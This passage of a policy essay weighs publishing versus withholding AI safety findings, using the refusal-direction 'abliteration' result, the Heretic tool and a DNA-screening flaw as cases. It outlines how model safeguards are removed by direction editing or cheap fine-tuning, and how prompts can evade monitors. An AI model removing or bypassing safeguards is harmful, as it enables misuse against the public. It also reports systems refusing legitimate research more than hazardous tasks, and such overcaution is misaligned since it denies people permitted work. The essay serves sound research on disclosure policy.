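If a result is simple, someone else will probably find it soon, and keeping it secret may do little except leave defenders unprepared. Other researchers could certainly have found the refusal direction. According to the post, comparing average activations was already a common way to find a concept's direction. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had found directions for harmfulness in one chat model, and adding such a direction raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Belrose and colleagues had a technique for erasing a concept at every layer and had tried it on parts of speech and gender bias. Nanda had considered it standard wisdom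 that most concepts correspond to a single direction. The experiment was a fallback after the team struggled to learn much from tracing the detailed computation behind refusal.

Still, the last step was not obvious. Rimsky and colleagues had extracted a refusal direction in 2023, but steering with it only changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions and did not get past its refusals when it wrote freely. Nina Rimsky then guided the early work on refusal that led to the 2024 result, so the people who took the last step already knew the problem. The post mentions nobody who had found the edit independently. Others would probably have found it eventually, but it isn't clear from this record whether they would have needed two months or two years.

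AI models may shorten the wait. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to make a small Qwen model better at mathematics. Astra was told in the prompt that the small model might be getting stuck in loops, but not how to fix this. It generated pairs of short texts with and without repetition, used them to compute a direction for looping, and edited the weights accordingly. Wang and colleagues show that the edit is a special case of activation steering. The case suggests that someone with a capable model can now get from a general idea to a working edit without expert help. That makes it less useful to keep the details secret, but riskier to publish the idea. Astra's training data probably included papers on steering, so the case doesn't show that an AI model would have invented the technique.

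Even if attackers would soon discover a result themselves, that is not enough to justify publishing it. Suppose they would find an unpublished result in six months, and developers need a year to build a defence once they know about it. If the researchers publish immediately, attackers can use the method for 12 months before the defence is ready. If the researchers tell nobody, and developers notice the attacks three months after they begin, attackers have 15 months before the defence is ready in month 21. If the researchers immediately warn developers in private, attackers have six months. With these numbers, publishing is better than silence but worse than a private warning. In all three cases, the defence never reaches weights that people have already downloaded, so attackers can keep using the method on those copies.

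Researchers can also argue that someone else will publish any result, however dangerous, and if a whole field reasons this way, everyone publishes because they expect the others to. The strength of the argument depends on how strong the evidence is that other groups are close to the particular result.

### Unrestricted models for everyone

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann defends much more than publishing papers. Weidmann develops Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), users can start the tool by typing two lines, and it sometimes finishes within minutes.

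Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". A handful of companies decide what their models may talk about, which in Weidmann's view creates a stifling intellectual climate. Weidmann's larger worry is that if the powerful have unrestricted models and nobody else does, this "will lock in power structures forever". Weidmann is therefore working to keep Heretic available even if hosting platforms take down the edited models.

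The premise is plausible, because a company can run its own models without safeguards whenever it likes, and Anthropic already offers selected organisations a version of its most capable public model with some safeguards lifted. Taking edited open models off the internet would change neither fact. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar case, that open weights may be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", but concedes that criminals could use the same models for hacking, harassment or terrorism. Heretic only partly meets Weidmann's concern, because it gives the public unrestricted access to open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months.

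Some people have good reasons to want a model that never refuses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research centre, said that law enforcement may use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Weidmann claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. His claim is hard to check because people run these models on their own computers. NPR found only anecdotes, and they were less reassuring. Several people on X said they had used edited models to make pornography, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to another who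 wanted help with scam calls.

A packaged tool also reaches people whom a paper does not. Schwartz said that removing a model's safeguards used to take a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Companies have also begun to sell models with their safeguards removed. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a start-up called Abliteration, whose latest product is GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards.

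Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to the publication Transformer about Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. He said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is quite different from offering edited models to everyone (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Woodward accepts that security professionals find such models useful. Catherine Flick, a technology ethics professor, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

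Weidmann's argument is in tension with the claim that the refusal paper added no new risk. If access to unrestricted models shifts power, then a tool that provides it in minutes is significant, and it benefits criminals along with everyone else. Both views can be true if the paper changed little but the tool changed a lot. Nanda's remarks about libraries and tutorials give this position some support, but it is a better defence of publishing papers than of publishing tools.

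### Arditi's later view

In November 2026, Arditi told Transformer, "I honestly feel a bit torn," when Stokel-Walker asked whether platforms such as Hugging Face should host edited models. The question was about hosting, so the answer did not retract the 2024 decision to publish. In Stokel-Walker's summary, Arditi sees a choice between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions, and wants something in between. Arditi would like researchers to look for ways to let users customise a model without removing every safeguard. A security tester, for instance, might want a model that discusses malware freely but still refuses to help with a bomb, a distinction Heretic is not designed to make.

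### What the position depends on

Arditi and colleagues' original reasoning holds if nearly everyone capable of serious harm could already fine-tune a model, so that the easier method mainly added users who were not dangerous. Nanda's account shows that demand was high, but not who the users were or what they did with the models.

The case for outside researchers holds only if they find flaws or defences that the large companies would miss or keep to themselves, and if developers then act on them. GLM-5.3 is a discouraging example on the second point, because the method still worked on it even though Z.ai released it more than two years after the method became public. The rediscovery argument holds only if other people are close to the same result and private warnings would fail, either because they leak or because they don't reach the people who could build a defence.

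Weidmann's position depends on companies and governments still having unrestricted models under any restrictions, which seems likely, and on legitimate use outweighing the harm, which nobody has measured. It also depends partly on values. Someone who cares enough about independence from a few AI companies might accept more crime in exchange, whatever the figures turned out to be.

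## The case for staged disclosure and restricted access

Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, though arguments about openness often overlook them. With staged disclosure, they warn a model's developers first and publish later. With restricted access, they publish their findings but give the code or data only to people they have vetted. Supporters of these options want most interpretability research to be published as usual. They would withhold specific details, for a time or from some readers, where those details would help attackers more than defenders.

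### The software model

Staged disclosure comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes the program, the company writes a fix, and the researcher then publishes the details, often after about a month.

In 2019, OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-2, an early language model. It described the staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and held back the weights of the larger versions, fearing people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observed that both sides of this debate had borrowed their arguments from software security, and asked whether those arguments work for AI.

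Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it, so publication most helps those skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, a good fix exists, and the fix can easily reach everyone who needs it.

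Software flaws do well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Many programs install updates automatically, and the owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once. Attackers may also find the flaw on their own, since this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Keeping the flaw secret therefore leaves users exposed, while a private warning followed by publication does them little harm.

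Flaws in mechanical locks are hard to fix once they are published. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each affected building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Their framework counts only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of science, so a finding that a paper would increase misuse isn't enough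 to justify withholding it.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason doesn't apply directly to removing a model's refusals, because doing so doesn't exploit a social habit. Their question about whether a fix can reach everyone is still relevant, and the answer depends on where the model runs.

A provider can repair a hosted model, much as a website's owner can repair the site. If researchers learn how to write prompts that evade a monitor, they can tell the provider, wait while it retrains the monitor or adds another check, and then publish. But the repair may not last. Shevlane and Dafoe mention Grover, a model designed to generate fake news so that its makers could study the threat. When the makers filtered Grover's articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the makers retrained the detector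 on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. The same reasoning favours publishing how probes work in general but keeping private the trained probe that guards a particular product.

Delaying publication protects open-weight models less than hosted ones. Suppose researchers find a jailbreak that works on one of each, and agree to wait 90 days before publishing it. Both developers fix the problem by day 60. Publishing the jailbreak on day 90 then does little harm to the hosted model, because all its users have the repaired version. But anyone who wants to misuse the open-weight model can keep the old copy, and the jailbreak will work on that copy indefinitely.

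Open-weight models are harder to fix than locks after a flaw is disclosed. A landlord who hears about the master-key flaw has a reason to change the locks, but the person running a downloaded model may be the attacker, who won't install a patch that restores its refusals.

A private warning after a model is released could help the developer make the next model harder to attack, although two years of public warning did not prevent the abliteration of GLM-5.3. A warning before release is more useful because the developer can still change the weights or decide not to release them.

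Researchers can also release only part of their work. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools help different people. An insight helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to the less skilled, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. On this view, Arditi and colleagues could have described the refusal direction without linking to code. That might have slowed the casual users whose numbers Nanda underestimated, but probably not for long, because the core of the method is one short equation. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that publishing a paper without code often leads to further work that makes the result easier to apply.

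### Deciding case by case

Barez and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to weigh the potential harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviours, and to withhold them when the harm warrants it. Before releasing a detailed account of how a deployed model fails, researchers should work with its developer to fix the problem. Developers should combine several kinds of safeguard and consider testing them against attackers who know exactly how they work. Publishing the design of a safeguard that survives this test adds little risk.

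The same survey rejects restrictions on interpretability research itself. Openness lets outsiders check and repeat results and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden, and a better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defence. Researchers can follow both pieces of advice by withholding details about particular deployed systems and publishing general methods. However, the refusal direction result is hard to classify, because it is both a general finding about how chat models work and a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour in 13 of them. Those models came from several developers, so a private warning would have had to reach every developer. Barez and colleagues also address their advice about withholding to researchers, who usually benefit from publishing.

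In 2023, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a way to decide how widely to share interpretability research. They worried that a better understanding of models might help companies build more powerful ones faster than it helped anyone make them safe. They saw no general answer, and recommended judging each piece of work by how much it advances safety compared with capabilities. Researchers would publish low-risk work widely and show high-risk work first to a small number of trusted people and organisations. The procedure could also work for findings that help attackers, if researchers weighed the safety benefit against the risk of misuse instead.

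Hobbhahn and Chan conceded that the effects of publishing are often hard to predict, and thought the tools most useful for safety would probably also be the most useful for capabilities. They also expected a few publications to account for most of the impact. A group that has published five minor results without causing harm has therefore learned little about what a major one would do.

Some of the researchers consulted thought publication was the wrong place to focus. Nanda thought that the choice of research mattered more, because work too harmful to publish is probably not worth doing, and that newcomers worried far too much about whether to publish. Stephen Casper also thought it was often better to avoid work too risky to publish. This advice is hard to apply to a finding like the refusal direction, because nobody could be sure how useful it would be to attackers until the experiment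 had worked.

Showing work to trusted people first also puts independent researchers at a disadvantage, since they may have nobody suitable to ask.

### Checklists, flaw reports and outside evaluators

Current practice involves much less deliberation than this. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks about safeguards for high-risk releases in its checklist. It suggests usage restrictions or safety filters, and asks for a good-faith effort. In a separate question about broader impacts, it tells authors to point out any direct path to a harmful application, and suggests remedies such as restricted release and publishing defences alongside attacks.

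Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, answered "No" to both questions. The study examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in small open models, and Trott explained that it created no new language models and that its data were unlikely to be misused. That answer is reasonable, as "not applicable" probably was for the sparse-autoencoder papers above. For a paper on removing refusals, the broader-impacts question would fit better than the safeguards question, because the path to harm is direct. But researchers could answer it fully by describing the risk and still release everything.

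Authors complete a checklist when they submit a paper, and by then they have often decided what to release. A system for reporting flaws can involve developers earlier. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed that outside researchers report AI flaws in a standard format, and that developers set up programmes to receive the reports and legally protect people who act in good faith. They also proposed a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, which would help when a finding, such as the refusal direction, applies to many companies' models.

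A company could also give outside evaluators access to a closed model's internals, on condition that it may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay would give the company time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. But the company would also have some influence over when a report that might embarrass it is published.

### Testing before weights are released

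Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers of powerful open-weight models to try to abliterate them before release and to publish the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, Hadley thinks the proportionate response may be a controlled release or no release. Hadley values open models and wants them to be safer, after a pilot test in which two models without safeguards complied with nearly every harmful request. In mid-2026, Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an abliteration test, and thought a competent team could find out within a few weeks whether a model's safeguards come off.

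This proposal puts the warning before a model's release, when a fix can still protect every copy. It relies on open research, because a developer can test only against methods it knows. This is also a weakness, since someone may find a better method after the release, as happened when researchers moved from removing one refusal direction to removing several. Abliteration works so widely that most open chat models would probably fail the test today. The main decision would then be how capable a model has to be before failing the test should stop its release.

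Hadley would also extend responsibility to the platforms that host models and to the companies that run them for customers. Those companies could check customers who use stripped models on a large scale. Someone running a small model on a home computer would escape such checks, but the largest open-weight models need far more hardware, and many people who wanted to misuse one would have to rent that hardware.

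### A paper with restricted data

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for sequences resembling known toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. The researchers published the flaw in *Science* after following the staged disclosure process for software vulnerabilities almost step by step.

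In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used open-source AI tools to redesign the poison ricin. They produced thousands of versions with different sequences that should still fold into much the same shape. According to a podcast from Microsoft Research, the versions got past the screening software at two large DNA manufacturers. A White House biosecurity official called this the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, meaning a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

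Horvitz and Wittmann told the manufacturers and a few trusted contacts, some of them in government, about the flaw. Wittmann recalls that the main screening systems had a patch within a week or two. The team then extended the test to 72 proteins, and in about July 2024 disclosed the flaw and the fix to an industry association that now has more than 40 members. They released a preprint that December and published the *Science* paper in October 2025.

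The team took between a year and a half and nearly two years to decide what to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and build on the work, and some feared that the details would help attackers. The peer reviewers at *Science* then asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had withheld.

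The authors eventually published the paper but restricted the most sensitive material. For each item, they asked what harm someone might do with it, and whether publishing it would add to what that person could already do. This test of counterfactual uplift led them to release more, and the *Science* paper restored much of the information that the preprint had left out.

They sorted the remaining material into three tiers. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, which would save an attacker from having to set up the AI tools. The second adds which sequences got past the screening software. The third contains the code for the whole process.

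The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to all three. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and a co-author of the paper, says most applicants should be able to get access. They need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can contest the decision. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The rules also allow material to be declassified once the risk subsides and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment pays for the system.

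These arrangements are much more developed than asking authors to use their judgement. The criteria are explicit, and the authors don't decide alone who sees their data. But the decision isn't fully independent of them, because the organisation that decides who may check the paper also employs one of the authors.

The patch has held up fairly well. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could escape detection by ordering a redesigned gene in pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences into fragments and ran them through four patched screening tools. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Detection was much weaker for fragments that were very unlike the natural protein. The researchers expect this kind of screening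 to become less effective as AI design tools improve. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, who co-wrote both papers, would like to see such a study every six months.

Restricted access makes work like this harder to replicate. The follow-up came largely from the original team, which already had the data, and the follow-up's supplementary data are also available only through IBBIS. An outsider who wants to check either paper has to apply for access, wait for a decision and accept the terms. If the outsider finds a problem and the non-disclosure terms cover the evidence for it, they may be able to report the problem but not show the evidence.

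Other biosecurity researchers also favour restricted access. Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, proposes tiers of access based on a tool's level of risk. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, built a test of whether AI systems refuse dangerous biology tasks. They published two of the 107 tasks and restricted access to the full set, calling this "accepted biosecurity research practice". Nearly every system they tested refused legitimate research tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. This is a serious criticism of current safeguards, but it depends on how the researchers chose and classified the tasks. With only two tasks public, most readers can't judge whether the legitimate ones were as harmless as the result implies.

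## The case for closed circulation or prior review

Most supporters of staged disclosure expect researchers to publish eventually. Some people favor stricter limits. Under closed circulation, researchers share sensitive results only within a trusted group. Under prior review, a funder, an institution or an independent board can delay or refuse publication, even if the researchers object.

### Soares's closed network

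In a 2023 post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, supported interpretability research but argued that researchers should keep it private once it could significantly advance the most capable AI systems. He thought this because a better understanding of today's models could plausibly help companies build stronger ones. He expected that if the field ever learned enough to make a real difference to safety, it would stumble on serious capability improvements first, so it would need to go private before finding them.

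Soares concedes that secrecy slows research and would hinder a field that Soares wants to see grow. Soares also accepts that open sharing could in principle bring powerful AI sooner and still improve the chances of a good outcome, but doubts that it does. Soares guessed that interpretability was not yet close to dangerous insights, and thought that anyone urging secrecy should start with research that aims directly at more capable AI. Soares leaves researchers to weigh the benefits and harms themselves.

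To reduce the drawbacks of secrecy, Soares suggests a network across organisations. Its members would promise not to use their understanding to advance AI capabilities, and would share results freely with one another. Soares doesn't explain in the post who would admit members or what would happen to someone who broke the promise. One commenter proposed non-disclosure agreements and a central list of trusted people and organisations, and accepted that this would make research less efficient.

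Another commenter thought that secrecy does more harm than people realize, because tools improve when thousands of users complain, fix bugs and add features, as they have with PyTorch, the open-source software for building neural networks. In this commenter's view, people miss this because they picture interpretability as a search for a few big insights, which a small group could pursue in private. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further along if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. The refusal direction partly fits both pictures, since it began as a simple insight and spread through other people's tools.

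### From faster progress to attacks

Soares worries about faster AI progress and doesn't discuss attackers in the post. An insight that improves training mostly helps organisations with enough computing power to train large models, while a method for removing refusals helps anyone who has downloaded a model. Keeping such a method from the leading AI companies would achieve little if it reached the public.

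Members of Soares's network promise not to use what they learn to build more capable AI. A network meant to prevent misuse would also have to change that promise to one against leaking, because few interpretability researchers want to attack anyone themselves.

Soares's reassurance about timing doesn't apply to attacks either. The field may have been far from major capability gains in 2023, but the following year Arditi and colleagues published a working attack that they found by comparing averages. A fairly shallow understanding of a model can be enough to disable its safeguards.

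Other parts of the argument apply well to attacks. Nobody can withdraw a published method, so researchers who wait for proof of harm before closing their work will be too late. Soares thinks direct capabilities research should go private before interpretability does. By similar reasoning, people worried about misuse should restrict packaged attack tools and edited models before they restrict papers.

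### The unilateralist's curse

A secret is harder to keep when several groups know it, even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups that can each take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery. Suppose publication would do more harm than good, and each group tries to judge this correctly but may be wrong. If one group overestimates the benefits and publishes, the discovery becomes public even if all the others hold back.

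If each of N groups has an independent probability p of wrongly publishing, the probability that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten groups and p = 0.1, the probability that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%, even though each group is right nine times out of ten. With 20 groups, the chance is about 88%. Reducing it to 10% with ten groups would require each group to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

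The probability p that a single group judges publication positive depends on how harmful publication would be. In the paper's model, each group's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single group has a 16% chance of judging it positive, and the chance that at least one of four groups does so is about 50%. When publication is only mildly harmful, at least one group will nearly always go ahead.

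Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups pool their information or agree to follow a majority vote. In the example with ten groups, a majority would wrongly favour publication only about once in 7,000 cases. If the groups can't communicate, each should set a higher bar for publishing. In a version of the model where the average discovery is neither good nor bad to publish, a group should publish only if its estimate of the value of doing so exceeds 0.54 when there are two groups, or 1 when there are four.

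These figures assume that the groups make independent mistakes. Interpretability researchers read the same papers and often know one another, so their mistakes probably overlap. If ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of wrongful publication would stay at 10% even if they voted.

The unilateralist's curse applies only when several groups hold the result. It isn't clear whether anyone besides Arditi and colleagues had the edit that removes a model's refusals in early 2024. A closed network would deliberately create the conditions for the curse, because every member who learns a secret can release it. If 30 members each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45%. Adding members would improve the network's research but make a leak more likely.

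Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their advice, since many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among colleagues with the same access. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, draws on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse may have offset scholars' past tendency to defer too much to authority, whereas science now rewards those who publish first. That reply seems fair for machine learning, where a result can lose much of its value to its authors if a rival publishes it a month earlier.

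### Taking the decision away from authors

Hobbhahn and Chan propose that researchers consult trusted people about risky work but still decide for themselves whether to publish it. Supporters of prior review want someone else to be able to block publication, because researchers build their careers on papers and may overrate the benefits of their own.

University ethics committees rarely fill this role. In the United States, they protect study participants, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). An experiment on a downloaded model has no human participants, so a committee may never review it.

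*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes extending the DURC approach from biology to AI. It adapts each of the seven kinds of experiment that a United States biosecurity board had listed as grounds for concern. One item on the board's list is work that helps a pathogen resist treatment or evade detection. The AI version covers unpredictable or undetectable behaviour, and models released without enough protection against copying. The original wording arguably fits abliteration better, since abliteration makes a model resistant to its safeguards. Another item is work that changes which hosts a pathogen can infect. Its AI version covers falling costs that let more people misuse a model, which describes a tool like Heretic well.

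However, Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on generative AI as a whole counts as DURC. A category that broad can't help a board identify the few papers that need attention. Their recommendations are also milder than the biological comparison suggests. They want standard tests for abuse, independent attempts to break models, published test results and watermarks on AI-generated text. They do not call for a board that could refuse a paper, and they stress that the DURC label does not mean prohibition.

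Other proposals are stricter. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) suggests an international body that could require prior approval for high-risk AI research. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, wants research ethics committees to assess possible misuse early, much as medical committees review trials. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a binding veto with predefined triggers, collective decisions and a right of appeal. Their main concern is military use, and they limit the veto to transfer and deployment, "not inquiry or publication". But they also say institutions could delay publication until someone has assessed the risk.

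Germany already has a system for reviewing risky research in nearly every field. A 2024 progress report from its main research funder, the DFG, and the national academy Leopoldina calls research "concerning" if misuse could follow directly and the damage could be significant. It discusses generative AI as a new source of such risks. DFG applicants who see a direct risk must weigh it against the benefits and describe precautions. They should also attach an ethics committee's opinion if their university requires one. These committees mainly advise, although the guidelines accept that researchers may sometimes have to suspend a project or not begin it. Misuse could follow directly from a method for removing a model's refusals, so whether the method counts as "concerning" would depend on whether the affected models are capable enough to cause significant damage.

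### Early and late review

At Stanford University, Bernstein and colleagues ran a review in which an AI funding programme withheld grants until an interdisciplinary panel had finished discussing each project's risks with the researchers. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and dual use was among the issues it raised most often. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The panel could recommend against funding, but the programme kept the final decision.

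A panel that reviews proposals can only assess planned research. The refusal experiment was not the team's original plan, so a panel might have approved that plan without anticipating the attack.

By the time reviewers see a finished paper, they have little influence over the research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers that reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had flagged for ethics review. They found 446 that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. In 370 of these (83%), the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that caused the concern, and in 153 of the 370 they had mainly changed the wording. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

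The flags covered issues such as privacy and fairness as well as misuse, and the study could miss projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so the 83% doesn't show how authors would respond to a warning about a dangerous method. It is still evidence that one conference has little control once a paper goes elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues recommend a compulsory early review and confidential disclosure of earlier flags when authors resubmit. Neither measure would help if the authors had already posted the method online.

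### Objections and replies

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Arditi and colleagues published their method, which allowed Wollschläger and colleagues to show that refusal involves more than one direction. Members of a closed network could check one another's work, but they would probably share assumptions that an outsider would question. A board could limit the loss of outside scrutiny by delaying papers instead of refusing them, or by withholding only the code.

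Large companies might gain an advantage, because they employ many interpretability researchers and could expect places in any trusted network. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also worry that less established teams would struggle to comply with strict review. A network could admit people based on their commitments rather than their employers, but employees can't easily promise that their company will never use an insight to improve its products.

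Vague triggers for review are another problem. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, guidelines asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across 14 categories of damage. An interpretability review board could ask a narrower question, such as whether a paper gives a practical way to disable the safeguards of models that people have already downloaded. Most papers on sparse autoencoders would pass easily. But the board would flag *The Rogue Scalpel*, which warned developers that ordinary steering can weaken refusals, so it would still have to weigh the value of each warning.

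Reviewers may be slow or lack expertise. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 workshop at the University of Oxford where participants worried that existing committees might not keep up with AI research, and that its novelty might make them too strict. They suggested faster procedures and a panel of specialists. Adding reviewers with the power to refuse would make excessive strictness worse, because any one of them could block a harmless paper by mistake. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If a harmless paper needs approval from a funder, a university and a conference, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing it, the paper has a 27% chance of being blocked.

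Much of the relevant work is also outside any board's authority. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) observes that many earlier oversight systems bound only people with government grants and left much of the private sector to voluntary commitments. Most large AI models are privately funded. An independent researcher may have no institution overseeing their work, and a developer like Weidmann can release a tool without anyone's approval. Laws can cover more people than grant conditions do, and German rules on pathogen experiments already apply to private companies. But it would be much harder to apply such rules to anyone with a computer and a downloaded model.

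Even a strict national law would leave researchers abroad free to publish. Bostrom and colleagues point out that countries can themselves suffer from the unilateralist's curse, because the most permissive one decides what the world can read. An international body could address this only if the countries with active AI researchers joined it. Supporters of review can reply that a delay in one country still helps if nobody elsewhere is close to the same result.

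### Facts on which each view depends

Soares's argument requires interpretability to produce large capability gains before it produces enough understanding to make AI safe. Closed circulation works against attackers only if the network rarely leaks and outsiders would not soon find the results themselves. Its value also depends on how much slower or worse the research becomes without outside help. The unilateralist's curse strengthens the case only when several groups hold the same harmful result and don't all make the same mistakes.

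Prior review is worthwhile only if reviewers predict misuse better than authors do. The Stanford survey didn't measure whether they do. Biology has a longer history of such review and offers more evidence. Reviewers would also have to see a dangerous result before it becomes public and have authority over most of the people who could produce it.

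## What the refusal finding added to attackers' existing means

Arditi and colleagues published their method for removing refusals because they believed attackers could already do the same thing by other means. More than two years of evidence now bears on whether they were right. It shows fairly well what people did with the method, but it is harder to know what they would have done without it. The best guide to that is what fine-tuning and prompting could achieve before the method came out.

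### Fine-tuning and prompting before April 2024

In October 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on a single graphics card, and reduced its refusal rate to about 1%. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes an even smaller effort, in which fine-tuning on 100 hand-picked examples for about an hour on a consumer graphics card made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously refused.

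Unlike abliteration, fine-tuning also works on some models whose weights the attacker can't access. In the same month as Lermen's study, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from a commercial model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for a few dollars. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were still easy to remove this way, as were those of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1.

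Prompts gave more uneven results. GCG, the automated prompt search, matched abliteration in some of Arditi and colleagues' tests and beat it in others. But GCG usually needs a new search for every request, whereas with abliteration the model only has to be edited once.

An attacker in early 2024 could also download a model whose safeguards someone else had already removed. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that their makers had done this. The number of such models began to rise in mid-2023, around the release of Llama 2, and rose again after the French company Mistral released models that October. Nobody had yet published the edit, so the makers of these early models must have used other methods.

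Arditi and colleagues' reasoning was sound for determined attackers. Someone with $200 and some skill could remove the refusals from one of the largest open chat models of the time, and people without the money or skill could look for a copy with the refusals already removed.

### From a paper to a paid service

Abliterated models multiplied after publication. NPR puts the number on Hugging Face at about 600 in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. In a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in the name, three of which had more than 100,000 downloads. According to NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium where Samuel Hunter works, abliterated models now outnumber models with safeguards removed in other ways.

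The method became popular, but the paper may not be the main reason. About nine in ten of the abliterated models appeared after NPR's 2024 figure, and by then people had better tools and many more open models to edit. In Sokhansanj's broader data, uploads of uncensored models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, just after the refusal paper, but several companies also released new model families around then. Growth slowed in 2025, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new models. If that is right, the number of edited models depends at least as much on the supply of new models as on the available methods.

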